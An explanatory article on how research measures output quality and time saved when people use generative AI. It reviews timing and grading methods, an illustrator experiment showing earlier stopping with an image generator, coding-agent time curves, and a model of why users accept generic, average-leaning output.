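# Output quality and time saved when people work with generative AI

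## What output quality and time saved mean, and how studies measure them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. At work, people mostly use it as a chat model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers written requests in text), an image generator, or a coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and tests code over many steps with little supervision. A person who asks for a first draft gets one within seconds, but still has to read it, correct it and decide when to stop.

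People who receive work done with generative AI sometimes complain about it, and researchers have run many experiments to find out whether the time saved comes with lower quality. "Low quality" covers several different faults, and the amount of time saved depends on when researchers stop measuring.

### Generic, superficial and rushed work

Output quality is how good the finished work is by some stated measure. Generic output is competent work that does not fit the user's case, style or purpose, such as a cover letter that any applicant could send to any firm. Superficial output looks complete but lacks detail, reasoning or substance, such as a market report with a heading for every topic but no figures. The two faults often occur together, but output can have only one of them. A detailed marathon training plan is generic if it ignores the runner's bad knee. An email that gets the client,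 the project and the tone right can still be superficial because it contains no argument.

Rushed output is work that its user stopped improving or checking too early. "Rushed" describes how somebody worked, so a reader who sees only a finished cover letter cannot tell whether the applicant spent two minutes on it or two hours. Hours of revision can still produce a generic letter. Stopping after two minutes may also do no harm if more time would not have improved the letter, so a researcher needs to know what extra time would have improved before calling work rushed.

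"Slop", a popular word for bad AI writing, covers several of these faults. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the word, and sorted the answers into codes. Two codes, relevance (how well the content matches the task) and templatedness (reuse of the same sentence structures), relate closely to generic output. Density (the amount of substance for the length of the text) relates closely to superficial output. Other codes cover factual errors, bias, coherence and tone. None of the codes concerns the time or care that went into the writing. Shaib and colleagues also note that human writing can read as slop, so generic or thin text doesn't prove that an AI wrote it.

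### Measuring time

The simplest method is a timed task, in which researchers record how long people work on an assignment before handing it in, usually up to a time limit. In the experiment behind *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), for example, the longest recorded time is 20 minutes, even though slower participants might have needed longer.

Timed tasks can miss work that comes after the timing ends. Lijo (2026) illustrates this in *Counting the Bandages* with a thought experiment. Two analysts use the same AI model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the second analyst saved 28 more minutes. On the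 ledger view, which follows the work until someone uses it, the second analyst only passed those 28 minutes of work on to whoever finds the wrong figures. The first analyst's checking is an example of the verification burden, the time and effort needed to find errors in AI output.

Screen recordings give more detail than timing alone. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) recorded illustrators at work and had experts grade a snapshot from every 15 minutes. This let them plot quality against time spent, which they call the quality curve. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled 143 hours of software developers' screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, separating writing code from prompting an AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

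Analyzing recordings is slow, and they are often unusable. Becker and colleagues kept 74 of 128 videos, discarding those that had long broken stretches, disagreed with the developer's own time log or showed cheating. Chen and colleagues could not use the recordings of 73 of their 219 participants. Losing that many recordings distorts a result if the people whose recordings are lost work differently from everyone else. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two groups and found them alike on most background characteristics.

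Self-report is the cheapest method, and it comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. In one, people log the minutes they spent on a task they just finished, as Becker's developers did. This works tolerably unless they run a coding agent in the background. Some developers told METR (2026), the research organisation where Becker and colleagues work, that they could no longer say how long a task had taken because they did something unrelated while the agent worked.

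In the other form, people estimate how much time AI saved them, which means imagining the same work without it. METR (2026) used such questions in a survey of 349 technical workers and warned that people answer them unreliably. METR also distinguished speed gain (how much faster tasks get done) from value gain (how much more useful work results). One likely source of error is that people mistake work that feels easier for work that goes faster, as Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. They timed one group with a hidden timer and asked another group to predict the times. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to write up consultations. Their sense of time saved had no overall association with the measured change.

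### Measuring quality

In the most common design, experts grade the work blind, without knowing who used AI. Chen and colleagues had at least five raters score each illustration from 0 to 100, then rescaled each rater's scores so that harsh and lenient raters counted equally. Some researchers now have a chat model grade the work and compare its grades with human ones. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, the researchers averaged ten AI gradings of each response, and human graders scored a random tenth of the responses blind.

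Expert graders disagree, sometimes widely. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared pairs of experienced forecasters who had rated the same written explanations. The average correlation between two raters was 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors, trained on the same guide, mark up articles. The editors highlighted many of the same passages but agreed little better than chance on which articles were slop overall. Disagreement is worst when graders have no target to compare the work with. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), raters could compare a generated image with its target, but they had to rate an invented acronym by how funny they found it.

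Averaging scores from several graders evens out personal taste, but it does not remove a bias they all share, which may include a preference for long answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes a test in which annotators judged pairs of outputs again after researchers had reversed which one was longer. The researchers still could not separate a bias towards length from sound judgement, since a longer output may contain more useful analysis. This is a particular problem with superficial output, because length can make thin work look complete.

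Measuring correctness avoids much of this. Lijo counts as a defect anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation, and proposes that an auditor look for defects in the final work without knowing whether AI was used. But correctness only covers what has a right answer, so a memo with every figure right can still be generic and thin. Becker and colleagues similarly object that programming experiments that rely on automatic scoring miss much of what makes code good.

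Readers' judgments capture aspects of quality that correctness doesn't. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used blind pairs, each with one passage by a person and one by an AI. Readers judged quality and style separately. For quality, they saw only the pair and chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw a passage by the author both were imitating and chose the closer match. Separating the questions is useful because a passage can be judged better written but further from the author's style, which is roughly what it means for good writing to be generic.

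Readers' beliefs about the source of a text affect how they judge it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes how both people and AI evaluators judge the same text differently depending on the author named on it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* concludes that users' ratings of chat models depend more on their expectations than on the models' performance. Experiments can remove this bias by hiding the source, but in daily work the user always knows it.

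Researchers can also count later repairs. The developers in Becker's study logged the time they spent on each piece of code before another developer reviewed it and the time they spent on fixes afterwards. Lijo treats those fixes as the closest the data come to a count of errors the author missed. But unnoticed errors don't get repaired, so a small number of repairs can mean either that the work was clean or that the reviewer was inattentive.

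### Comparing work with and without AI

A randomised experiment assigns people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance, so a difference in results can be attributed to the AI. Without random assignment, people who use AI may differ from those who do not in skill, enthusiasm or the jobs they take on. In *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) find that most such experiments measure time, independent grades of quality, or both. Their main reservation is that laboratory tasks are artificial, so the results may not carry over to a real workplace. Becker and colleagues came closer to real work by using developers' own tasks. They fixed the task list before a simulated coin flip decided which tasks allowed AI, because otherwise a developer with AI might split one job into three and appear to have done more.

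When one group starts using a tool and a similar group does not, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the second group's change from the first group's. In the illustrators' experiment, 168 artists drew one picture without AI and a second with access to it, while 51 drew both without. If, hypothetically, scores rose by 5 points in the larger group and 2 in the smaller, the estimated effect of AI access would be 3 points, because the other 2 would have come from practice or something else that affected everyone. The method assumes that without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

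Studies report the size of an effect in points, percentages or standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. Expressing effects in SDs makes it possible to compare results measured on different scales. If grades have an SD of 10 points, a gain of 0.2 SD is 2 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range of values around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns against the common belief that a single published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

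### One memo, written three ways

In an invented example, an office worker has to write a one-page memo, which a blind grader will mark out of 7. Written by hand, the memo takes 60 minutes and earns a 6. If a chat model drafts it and the worker changes a few sentences, the memo takes 20 minutes and earns a 5. If the worker instead spends 60 minutes with the chat model, checking facts and rewriting weak passages, the memo earns a 6.5.

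| Way of working | Minutes per memo | Grade out of 7 | Grade points per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Chat model, light edits | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Chat model, careful revision | 60 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A manager who judges the work by minutes spent or by grade points per hour will want light edits, while a client who will act on this one memo will want careful revision. Measured by grade points per hour, three memos graded 5 are worth more than twice as much as one graded 6.5 if they take the same total time. That may suit routine notices, but it makes little sense for a board paper, because the board needs only one.

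Lijo defines time saved as one minus the average time with AI divided by the average time without it. By this measure, light edits save 1 − 20/60, or two thirds of the time, and careful revision saves none. A study that recorded only time would show no benefit from careful revision, even though it produced the best of the three memos.

Careful revision takes as long as writing by hand and gets a higher grade, so the remaining choice is between light edits and careful revision with the same tool. Careful revision takes 40 minutes longer than light edits and raises the grade by 1.5 points, or about 27 minutes a point. A worker who sends the lightly edited memo acts as if a point were worth less than that. Lijo does the same calculation for errors, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task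 and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the break-even defect cost is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool saves time overall only if an error takes less than ten hours to fix.

A trade-off is a choice among points like these, and the person who chooses may not be the one who is worse off. Here, the worker saves 40 minutes but the reader gets the weaker memo. Nobody had to accept a lower grade in this example, though, because a 6.5 was possible.

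If instead an hour of revision never lifted the memo above 5.5, perhaps because the worker could not get away from the structure of the AI's draft, everyone who used the chat model would lose quality, however patient they were. A researcher who saw only the 20-minute memos could not tell whether AI had forced the loss of quality or had offered a choice that many users settled in favour of time. Researchers therefore have to measure the quality people could have achieved as well as the quality of what they handed in.

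## Illustrators who stopped earlier when they had an image generator

Chen and colleagues ran their experiment with 219 artists in August and September 2024 and released the results in July 2025. In one day, each artist illustrated two short passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes per picture. After half an hour of instruction, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, a Chinese-language text-to-image generator comparable to Midjourney, for the second picture. The control group of 51 worked without AI both times.

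Many of the participants were students or beginners, although Chen and colleagues call them professional illustrators in the abstract. On average, they were about 23 and had a little over two years of work experience. Only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design. Most had used an image generator before.

Each artist received 100 yuan for taking part. In each of the two rounds, the best picture won 10,000 yuan, the next two won 5,000 each and the next five won 2,000 each. Pictures made with and without AI competed for the same prizes, and the artists did not know how many rivals they had. The twelve judges were university professors or people with at least five years in the industry. No judge saw more than one stage of the same picture, so judges could not reward visible progress.

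### The quality curve with and without AI

The slope of the quality curve is the return to time, or how many points additional work adds. Without AI, the artists' scores rose through most of the session, but the gains slowly shrank. Each additional 15 minutes raised scores measurably until about minute 120.

Pictures made with Tiamat scored an average of 53 out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level the same artists had needed 60 minutes to reach by hand. Scores then rose more slowly, and by minute 60 Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from another 15 minutes of work. AI's advantage was clear during the first hour but no longer statistically significant after minute 90. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, those with AI did not score significantly higher.

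Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kind of work that remains as a session goes on. An image generator produces a detailed picture immediately, and the artist then adjusts details or tries other ideas, which may or may not improve it. An artist working by hand spends most of the session adding detail, which judges give credit for.

Chen and colleagues drew the AI curve only from the 79% of artists with access to Tiamat who chose to use it. They compared each user's second picture with the same person's first, which removes lasting differences in talent. But this leaves out people who expected little from the tool, and their curves might look different. Practice and tiredness are less of a concern, because the artists who declined the tool and the control group had much the same curve in both rounds.

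The curve also excludes the 73 artists without usable recordings, who were younger on average than the rest (22.5 years against 24.9).

A harder problem is that an artist who stops at minute 60 leaves no snapshot at minute 90. Chen and colleagues checked for this by carrying each artist's last score forward, which assumes that further work would have added nothing. That is reasonable for people who stopped because they were no longer improving, but it flattens the AI curve by assumption, so it can't show that their scores would have levelled off. A better check splits the artists by how long they had worked on their first picture, and both halves showed a similar pattern.

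### When the artists stopped

Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes (0.63 SD). This figure compares all 168 artists who had access, whether or not they used the tool, with the control group, so the artists' choice of whether to use it does not bias the estimate. If access made no difference to the fifth who did not use the tool, those who did saved about 30 minutes on average.

Without AI, most artists worked up to the 150-minute limit. With AI, there were two clusters of finishers that the average doesn't show, one still near the limit and a new one around minute 60, where the AI curve goes flat. Many artists working by hand might have continued past 150 minutes if allowed, in which case the experiment understates both the time AI saved and the quality artists could reach by hand.

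Chen and colleagues tested whether the flat curve explains why artists finished early. They related artists' decisions to stop in each 15-minute interval to the points gained in the previous interval. When that gain was 10 points lower, artists were 3 percentage points more likely to stop. Most stopping came after intervals that had added fewer than 10 points. In about 6% of cases, the artist instead stopped right after a big jump, perhaps having reached a target score.

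Average final quality was 0.15 SD higher with access to AI, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.25). There were fewer weak pictures and more strong ones. Of the artists, 77% spent less time on the second of their two pictures. On that picture, 64% scored higher and 36% scored lower, even though the AI curve lay above the other one throughout.

### Higher at every minute, lower at the end

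For example, a hypothetical artist might check progress every 15 minutes and stop as soon as the last 15 minutes have added fewer than 4 points.

| Minutes | Score by hand | Points gained | Score with AI | Points gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 25 | 25 | 53 | 53 |
| 30 | 36 | 11 | 62 | 9 |
| 45 | 46 | 10 | 67 | 5 |
| 60 | 54 | 8 | 70 | 3 |
| 75 | 60 | 6 | 72 | 2 |
| 90 | 65 | 5 | 74 | 2 |
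| 105 | 69 | 4 | 75 | 1 |
| 120 | 73 | 4 | 76 | 1 |
| 135 | 75 | 2 | 77 | 1 |
| 150 | 76 | 1 | 78 | 1 |

The score with AI is higher in every row. Under the same stopping rule, the artist stops at minute 135 with 75 points when working by hand, and at minute 60 with 70 points when using AI. The artist saves 75 minutes, but the finished picture scores 5 points lower.

By the artist's own standard, stopping after 60 minutes with AI was the better choice. The artist's rule treats 15 minutes as worth 4 points, so another 75 minutes would have used time worth 20 points to raise the score by only 7, from 70 to 77. After subtracting the value of the time spent, the picture made by hand in 135 minutes is worth 75 − 36 = 39 points to the artist, and the AI picture is worth 70 − 16 = 54. The artist chose the lower score, but it is awkward to call the result rushed, because the average artist using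 Tiamat had little left to gain after minute 60.

### A rational choice or lost interest

Chen and colleagues put "worse motivation" in their title, but much of their evidence suggests that people responded sensibly to a changed return on effort. Similarly, *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), a feature in the University of Hong Kong's HKU Bulletin, calls stopping at minute 60 "a rational trade-off", but a few lines later it quotes Jie Gong, one of the four researchers, on "better technology, worse motivation".

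Part of the disagreement is about what "motivation" means. Chen and colleagues measure it by the slope of the quality curve, since the slope determines when people stop. In ordinary speech, a person who stops because more work wouldn't improve the result hasn't lost motivation. Losing motivation would mean stopping sooner than before even when more work would improve the result just as much.

The paper's main argument against lost interest is that the link between gains and stopping was equally strong in both rounds and both groups. In each case, a gain one point lower went with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance of stopping. But in the same regressions, the constant, which is the predicted chance of stopping after an interval with no gain, rose from 0.101 in the first round to 0.172 in the second for the artists who got AI. After a gain of 5 points, these artists' predicted chance of stopping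 was about 9% without AI and about 16% with it.

That shift is large. It raised the chance of stopping as much as a fall of more than 20 points in the gain would, and most stopping happened after intervals that had added fewer than 10 points. So "the same decision rule" describes how strongly the artists reacted to a change in the return, but not how ready they were to stop at a given return.

The estimate is imprecise, however. The two constants differ by a little under two standard errors. The control group's constant also rose, from 0.107 to 0.123, perhaps because the artists were tired by the second picture. Subtracting that rise leaves a difference of roughly one standard error. Even a real shift could have a cause other than boredom, since someone who only wants a good picture has less reason to continue at 70 points than at 40, even if another 15 minutes would add the same amount to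 both.

Only eight pictures won a prize in each round, so a few more points mattered a lot to an artist near the top and very little to one in the middle. An artist who guessed that their picture had no chance had good reason to stop. Bigger prizes might have kept more people working, but evidence from writing gives little reason to expect a large effect. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) paid participants by score, by tournament or by lottery, and the choice of scheme had limited effects on quality and on how people used the AI.

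To test whether the illustrators had lost interest, the study would have needed them to make a third picture without the image generator. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that did test people without the tool afterwards. Of the participants who had an AI assistant, 61% said they mainly used it to get answers directly. In the later test, this group solved the fewest problems and skipped the most, while people who had avoided the assistant skipped about 7%. Since participants chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for answers may have been less persistent from the start.

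The value of the saved time also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Students who finished early had to stay until 50 minutes into the session. Those with access to AI worked as long on average as those without, wrote essays that graders rated 0.34 SD higher, and reported 11% more enjoyment.

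That is what rational people would do if they gained nothing by leaving early, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes people lose interest. But it is weak evidence either way, because 35 minutes is little time to read up on a topic and write an essay, and few students may have had time to spare. The illustrators, by contrast, worked remotely, in their own studios or classrooms, and could spend a saved hour however they liked.

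### How many pictures got worse because of AI

The 36% figure is not the share of artists whom AI made worse. Each artist's two pictures illustrated different passages, and nobody draws equally well every time. In the control group, the correlation between first-round and second-round scores was only 0.43. If AI and practice had no effect, about half of the artists would still have scored lower the second time.

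A rough calculation with the measured effect makes the same point. If AI had lifted every artist by exactly 0.15 SD, scores followed a bell curve and chance affected scores as much as it did in the control group, about 44% of artists would have scored lower on their second picture. Only 36% did, so the falls need no special explanation. Chen and colleagues overlook how much scores vary by chance when they argue that, because the AI curve is higher at every point, more than 64% should have improved if the artists had not been trading quality for time.

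Chen and colleagues also stress that most of the artists whose scores fell had cut their time (30% of all the artists, out of the 36% whose scores fell). But 77% of all the artists had cut their time, including 83% of those whose scores fell and 73% of those whose scores rose. With 168 artists, a gap of that size could easily be chance. They report that the joint pattern of time and quality changes differed from the control group's (p = 0.005). But the test would also show a difference if far more people in one group had cut their time and quality had changed in exactly the same way in both. They give the shares for the four combinations of time and score changes only for the treatment group.

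Working time also explained little of the variation in artists' final scores. Without AI, artists who worked ten minutes longer scored about 0.3 points higher. At that rate, stopping 24 minutes earlier would lower a score by less than one point. With AI, there was no such relationship. Skilled artists may finish quickly, so this comparison between artists probably understates how much extra time would improve one artist's score.

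Among artists who used AI, first-round scores hardly predicted second-round scores (a correlation of 0.13). Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool takes over the manual technique in which artists differ most. If so, an artist whose first picture scored well because of fine drawing would lose that advantage with Tiamat, no matter how long they worked.

The stopping rule remains a plausible reason for some of the falls in quality. The data firmly show that AI shortened the work and greatly raised early quality, and that final quality did not drop on average.

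### Why flattening is not inevitable

Chen and colleagues go further and call the flatter curve a mathematical inevitability. They argue that if reaching excellence takes as long as before, a faster start must leave less to gain per minute afterwards. The arithmetic is right. Suppose excellence is 75 points, as in the invented example, and takes 135 minutes by hand. After the first 15 minutes, an artist working by hand has 50 points left to gain in 120 minutes, or 0.42 a minute. An artist with AI is already at 53 points and has 22 left to gain in the same 120 minutes, or 0.18 a minute.

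The conclusion depends on the 135 minutes. If a better tool brought the artist to 75 points by minute 60, the 22 points would take 45 minutes, or 0.49 points a minute. That is steeper than the curve for working by hand, despite the faster start. So the flattening was specific to Tiamat in 2024. A tool that helped with corrections as much as with first drafts could lift the late part of the curve, and newer image generators may already do some of that.

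The evidence only roughly confirms the assumption, even for Tiamat. The gap at minute 150 was not statistically significant, but many AI users had left by then, and the small number remaining makes the estimate imprecise. Gong (2026) lists the paper in a CV of August 2026 as under revision for *Management Science*, and the argument still relies on the July 2025 text.

### Similar curves in writing and coding

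Chen and colleagues expect the same pattern in academic papers and business reports, but they have no data on either. The pattern may not hold for writing, where revision might remain worthwhile for longer. A writer can replace a single weak sentence in an AI draft and leave the rest alone, whereas changing one detail in a generated image often means generating the whole picture again or painting over it.

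Studies of writing usually count prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues counted minutes. *Unlocking Creativity with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 139 people had 15 minutes to devise a way of making money from a $10 fund. Researchers randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT at most once, four to six times, or at least nine times. Raters gave the proposals average creativity scores of 3.49, 4.02 and 3.39, respectively. The heaviest use of AI led to less creative proposals than moderate use, but since everyone had the same 15 minutes, each extra prompt also left less time to think.

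Atzori and colleagues found a similar pattern among 360 people, mostly students, who wrote about 150 words on an imaginary creation. Scores rose with the number of prompts up to about eight and then fell. The writers chose how many prompts to send and averaged around three, so the decline is based on few people. Longer texts scored higher when people wrote without AI, but length did not reliably predict scores when AI was available. Working time on the pictures likewise became a poor guide to quality when illustrators had an image generator.

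Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what further work adds to a draft in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They analysed 869 keystroke logs of people revising computer science abstracts, some written by researchers and some by AI. Edits improved the weakest passages but, on average, made the strongest quarter worse. A passage's quality before the edit explained far more of the change in quality than whether a person or an AI had written it.

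That supports a simple explanation for the flat curve, which is that a good first draft leaves little to fix, whoever wrote it. But Da Silva and colleagues used a computer to measure language features such as how clearly a sentence links its subject to its verb, and no reader judged the passages. A passage that scores very low or very high partly by luck will also tend to move back towards the average after any edit.

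Cover letters give the clearest evidence that extra time improves AI-assisted text. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI letter-writing tool that the job platform Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. Workers sent most of the AI letters with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. If the editing caused the difference, many workers stopped when more editing would still have raised their chances considerably. But workers may also have edited more carefully when the job suited them, in which case the better fit explains some of the extra offers.

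For coding, the best curves of quality against time describe agents working alone. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, and scored the results on cases the agents could not see. The full time allowance was 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task. Six models worked under limits ranging from 1/128 of that allowance to all of it, and every model scored higher with more time.

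The gains still flattened. On two tasks where Cole and colleagues tracked the score during a run, it rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of the time and by about 2 in the last quarter. For OpenAI's two GPT models, each doubling of the time limit added roughly 5 points, so the last 5 points took half of the full time. GPT-6 Astra's results against Claude Fable 5.2 also fit the illustrators' pattern of a fast start and a weaker finish. GPT-6 Astra led by 5 to 7 points at limits up to an eighth of the full time, but trailed by 10 at the end.

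Here, though, the late gains were still worthwhile. In a randomised test on five tasks, Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with the better of two half-length runs, judged by the practice cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher.

Some agents also stopped before they had to, and the deadline influenced when they stopped. When its instructions gave it four hours for the aircraft task, Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped after about one. It scored 14.3 points higher when they gave it eight hours, although most of those runs ended within four.

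## Why many users accept a generic result

The judges in the illustrators' experiment scored how good each picture was, not how closely it matched what the artist had in mind, so a generic picture could still score well. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023; last revised November 2026) presents a mathematical model of why people accept such work. It defines "fidelity" as how closely the output matches what the user would have made without AI. In the model, even people who understand the AI perfectly accept generic work, because explaining what they want takes effort.

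### How much to tell the AI

Both the user and the AI can do the task competently, and the only open question is taste. Castro and colleagues represent taste as a single number, θ (theta), which might be the political leaning a journalist wants in a news article. Across the population, θ follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σₚ. The AI has learned this curve exactly in training, so it starts with accurate information about people's preferences in general but none about this particular user's.

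The user can work alone, which produces exactly θ and takes a fixed amount of time and effort, Γ (gamma). Γ is high for long, laborious tasks, and an employer who expects staff to use AI in effect raises it.

A user who turns to the AI has to decide how carefully to explain θ. Prompts, follow-up requests and manual edits all count as parts of one message, s, which lands near θ with some random error. The user chooses the typical size of that error, σᵤ. A careful explanation has a small σᵤ and a hasty one a large σᵤ. The AI then returns the output with the smallest expected squared distance from θ, which is a weighted average of the message and the population's average taste:

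output = (1 − w) × s + w × μ, where w = σᵤ² / (σₚ² + σᵤ²)

If the user explains nothing, w is 1 and the output is μ, whatever the user wanted. This is the default output.

The user picks the σᵤ that makes this loss as small as possible:

L = E + λI

Here E is the fidelity error, the average of (output − θ)². It works out as w(1 − w)σₚ² + w²(θ − μ)². The part with σₚ² comes from the random error in the message, and the part with (θ − μ)² comes from the pull towards the average. I is the information cost, a measure that economists use in research on limited attention:

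I = −½ ln w

It measures how much more the message reveals about this user's taste than the population's taste does. A message that reveals nothing has w = 1 and takes no effort. Each halving of w adds about 0.35 to I, while the error left to remove keeps shrinking, and a perfect description would take infinite effort.

λ (lambda) is the weight the user gives to the effort of explaining, in units of fidelity error. It is low when the tool makes explaining easy or when the user cares a lot about the result, as an artist might. It is high for a journalist rushing out breaking news. The user finds the smallest possible L, compares it with Γ, and chooses the option with the lower value.

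### Four people write a farewell speech

In an invented example, many people each have to write a farewell speech for a colleague, and the speeches differ only in how funny they are, from 0 (solemn) to 100 (all jokes). The writers' preferences average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, λ is 1 and Γ is 1.2. Errors are in squared standard deviations, so a speech that misses the writer's preference by 10 points has an error of 1, and one that misses by 5 points has an error of 0.25.

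| Wants | Best choice | Average result | Fidelity error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | Take the default | 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 58 | Take the default | 50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 70 | Explain to the AI | 66 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 80 | Work alone | 80 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The person who wants 55 has typical taste, so explaining can reduce the error by at most 0.25. A moderately careful message, with w at 0.5, would take 0.35 in effort. It would also raise the speech's average error to 0.31, because the random error in the message does more harm than the default's 5-point miss. So for people with common tastes, a vague brief can produce a worse speech than no brief.

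The default would give the person who wants 70 an error of 4, so explaining is well worth the effort. The best message lowers w, the weight the AI gives to the population's taste, to 0.22. Halving w again would take another 0.35 in effort and reduce the error by only about 0.21, so the user stops there, much as the illustrators stopped when more minutes were no longer worth the time. The speech comes out at 66 on average, rather than 70, because w is still above zero.

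The best result the AI could offer the person who wants 80 has a total loss of 1.28, slightly more than the 1.20 it costs to write the speech by hand. (In one of their own examples, Castro and colleagues set Γ to 1.4. With that value, only people about four standard deviations from the average would work alone, which is almost nobody.)

With these numbers, the roughly 61% of users within 8.7 points of the average take the default. Another 37% explain, and about 1.4% work alone.

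In the model, the speech matches taste worst for people just under 8.7 points from the average. Somebody who wants 58 gets a speech at 50 and ends up with nearly twice the fidelity error of somebody who wants 70. People this close to the average lose too little from the default to make explaining their taste worthwhile. They aren't worse off overall than people with more unusual taste, because they spend no effort, and the total loss never falls as taste becomes more unusual.

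Even with a better interface that lowers λ to 0.5, a little over half of all users still take the default. The threshold for explaining falls only from 8.7 points to about 7.5. The person who wants 58 now starts explaining, and the error falls from 0.64 to 0.29.

### Why outputs become more alike with an unbiased AI

The default speech is at 50, the population's true average, so the AI in this example has no slant. Yet 61% of people now give exactly the same speech, and those who explain what they want get a speech closer to 50 than they wanted. The standard deviation of all the speeches falls from 10 points to about 7.5, while their average stays at 50.

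AI output drifts towards the average because the AI correctly infers what users are likely to want. Many more people want a speech at 65 than at 75, so a request for 70 more likely came from somebody who slightly overstated a taste for 65 than from somebody who understated a taste for 75. An AI that aims a little below 70 will therefore be closer, on average, to what people want. But when it does this for everybody, unusual tastes become rarer in the finished work than among the people who produced it.

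Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, people's outputs vary less than their preferences, and that the variation shrinks further as explaining what they want takes more effort. If people can also work alone, the variation first falls as that effort rises and then partly recovers, because the people with the most unusual preferences stop using the AI and produce exactly what they want. *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (Kellogg Insight, 2023), an article about an early version of the model, treats their departure as a further cause of sameness, which is true of the text people make with AI but not of all text taken together.

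*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) includes a simulation in which an AI produced 100 campaigns without people. This default output was competent, with every campaign scoring 8 out of 10 for quality. On the researchers' creativity measure, however, the campaigns averaged 31.8, against 53.7 for those by people who worked with an ordinary assistant. Campaigns by people with a personalised assistant averaged about the same, at 52.3, so in this comparison human involvement mattered more than personalisation.

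If the AI were slanted and its default speech were at 53, everyone who accepted it would give a speech 3 points funnier than the average person wants. Compared with a default at 50, this would leave slightly more than half of users a little worse off and the rest a little better off. Total losses would barely change, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to detect the slant.

Output can also become more uniform with each new AI if developers train it on what people made with the last one. Castro and colleagues show that if everyone uses the AI and no taste lies beyond some maximum distance from the average, all output eventually collapses to the default. This cannot happen if some people would rather work alone than accept the default, because their work puts unusual tastes back into the training data.

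### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out errors such as a wrong figure or a flawed argument. It assumes that every output is usable and that outputs differ only in whose taste they fit. Castro and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave both the quality of the output and users' ability to judge it to future work. So the model can explain why a letter is generic, but not why someone sends one with an invented reference in it.

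The users also know the AI's default and can predict how much a given amount of explaining will help. The result therefore shows that sameness doesn't require laziness or error. In practice, though, people who misjudge the AI may explain too little or too much, even by their own standards.

It is less safe to assume that users know what they want before the AI responds. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about essays they had just written with an AI that suggested text as they typed, and analysed logs of 1,291 such writing sessions. The writers often read a suggestion before they had finished thinking, and then developed the idea in it. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. The AI was an old one built on GPT-3, and the researchers had deliberately made it opinionated, so the size of the effect may differ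 with current tools. But if a draft can change what its user wants, the user may be satisfied with a text very different from what they would have written alone, and the model would not account for that.

The model represents taste as one number and gives everyone the same λ. A real speech has many features, and a person might explain only the two that matter. The AI in the model also does not use the fact that someone explained at length. In the speech example, only people at least 8.7 points from the average do so, and an AI that took this into account could pull their speeches less toward the average.

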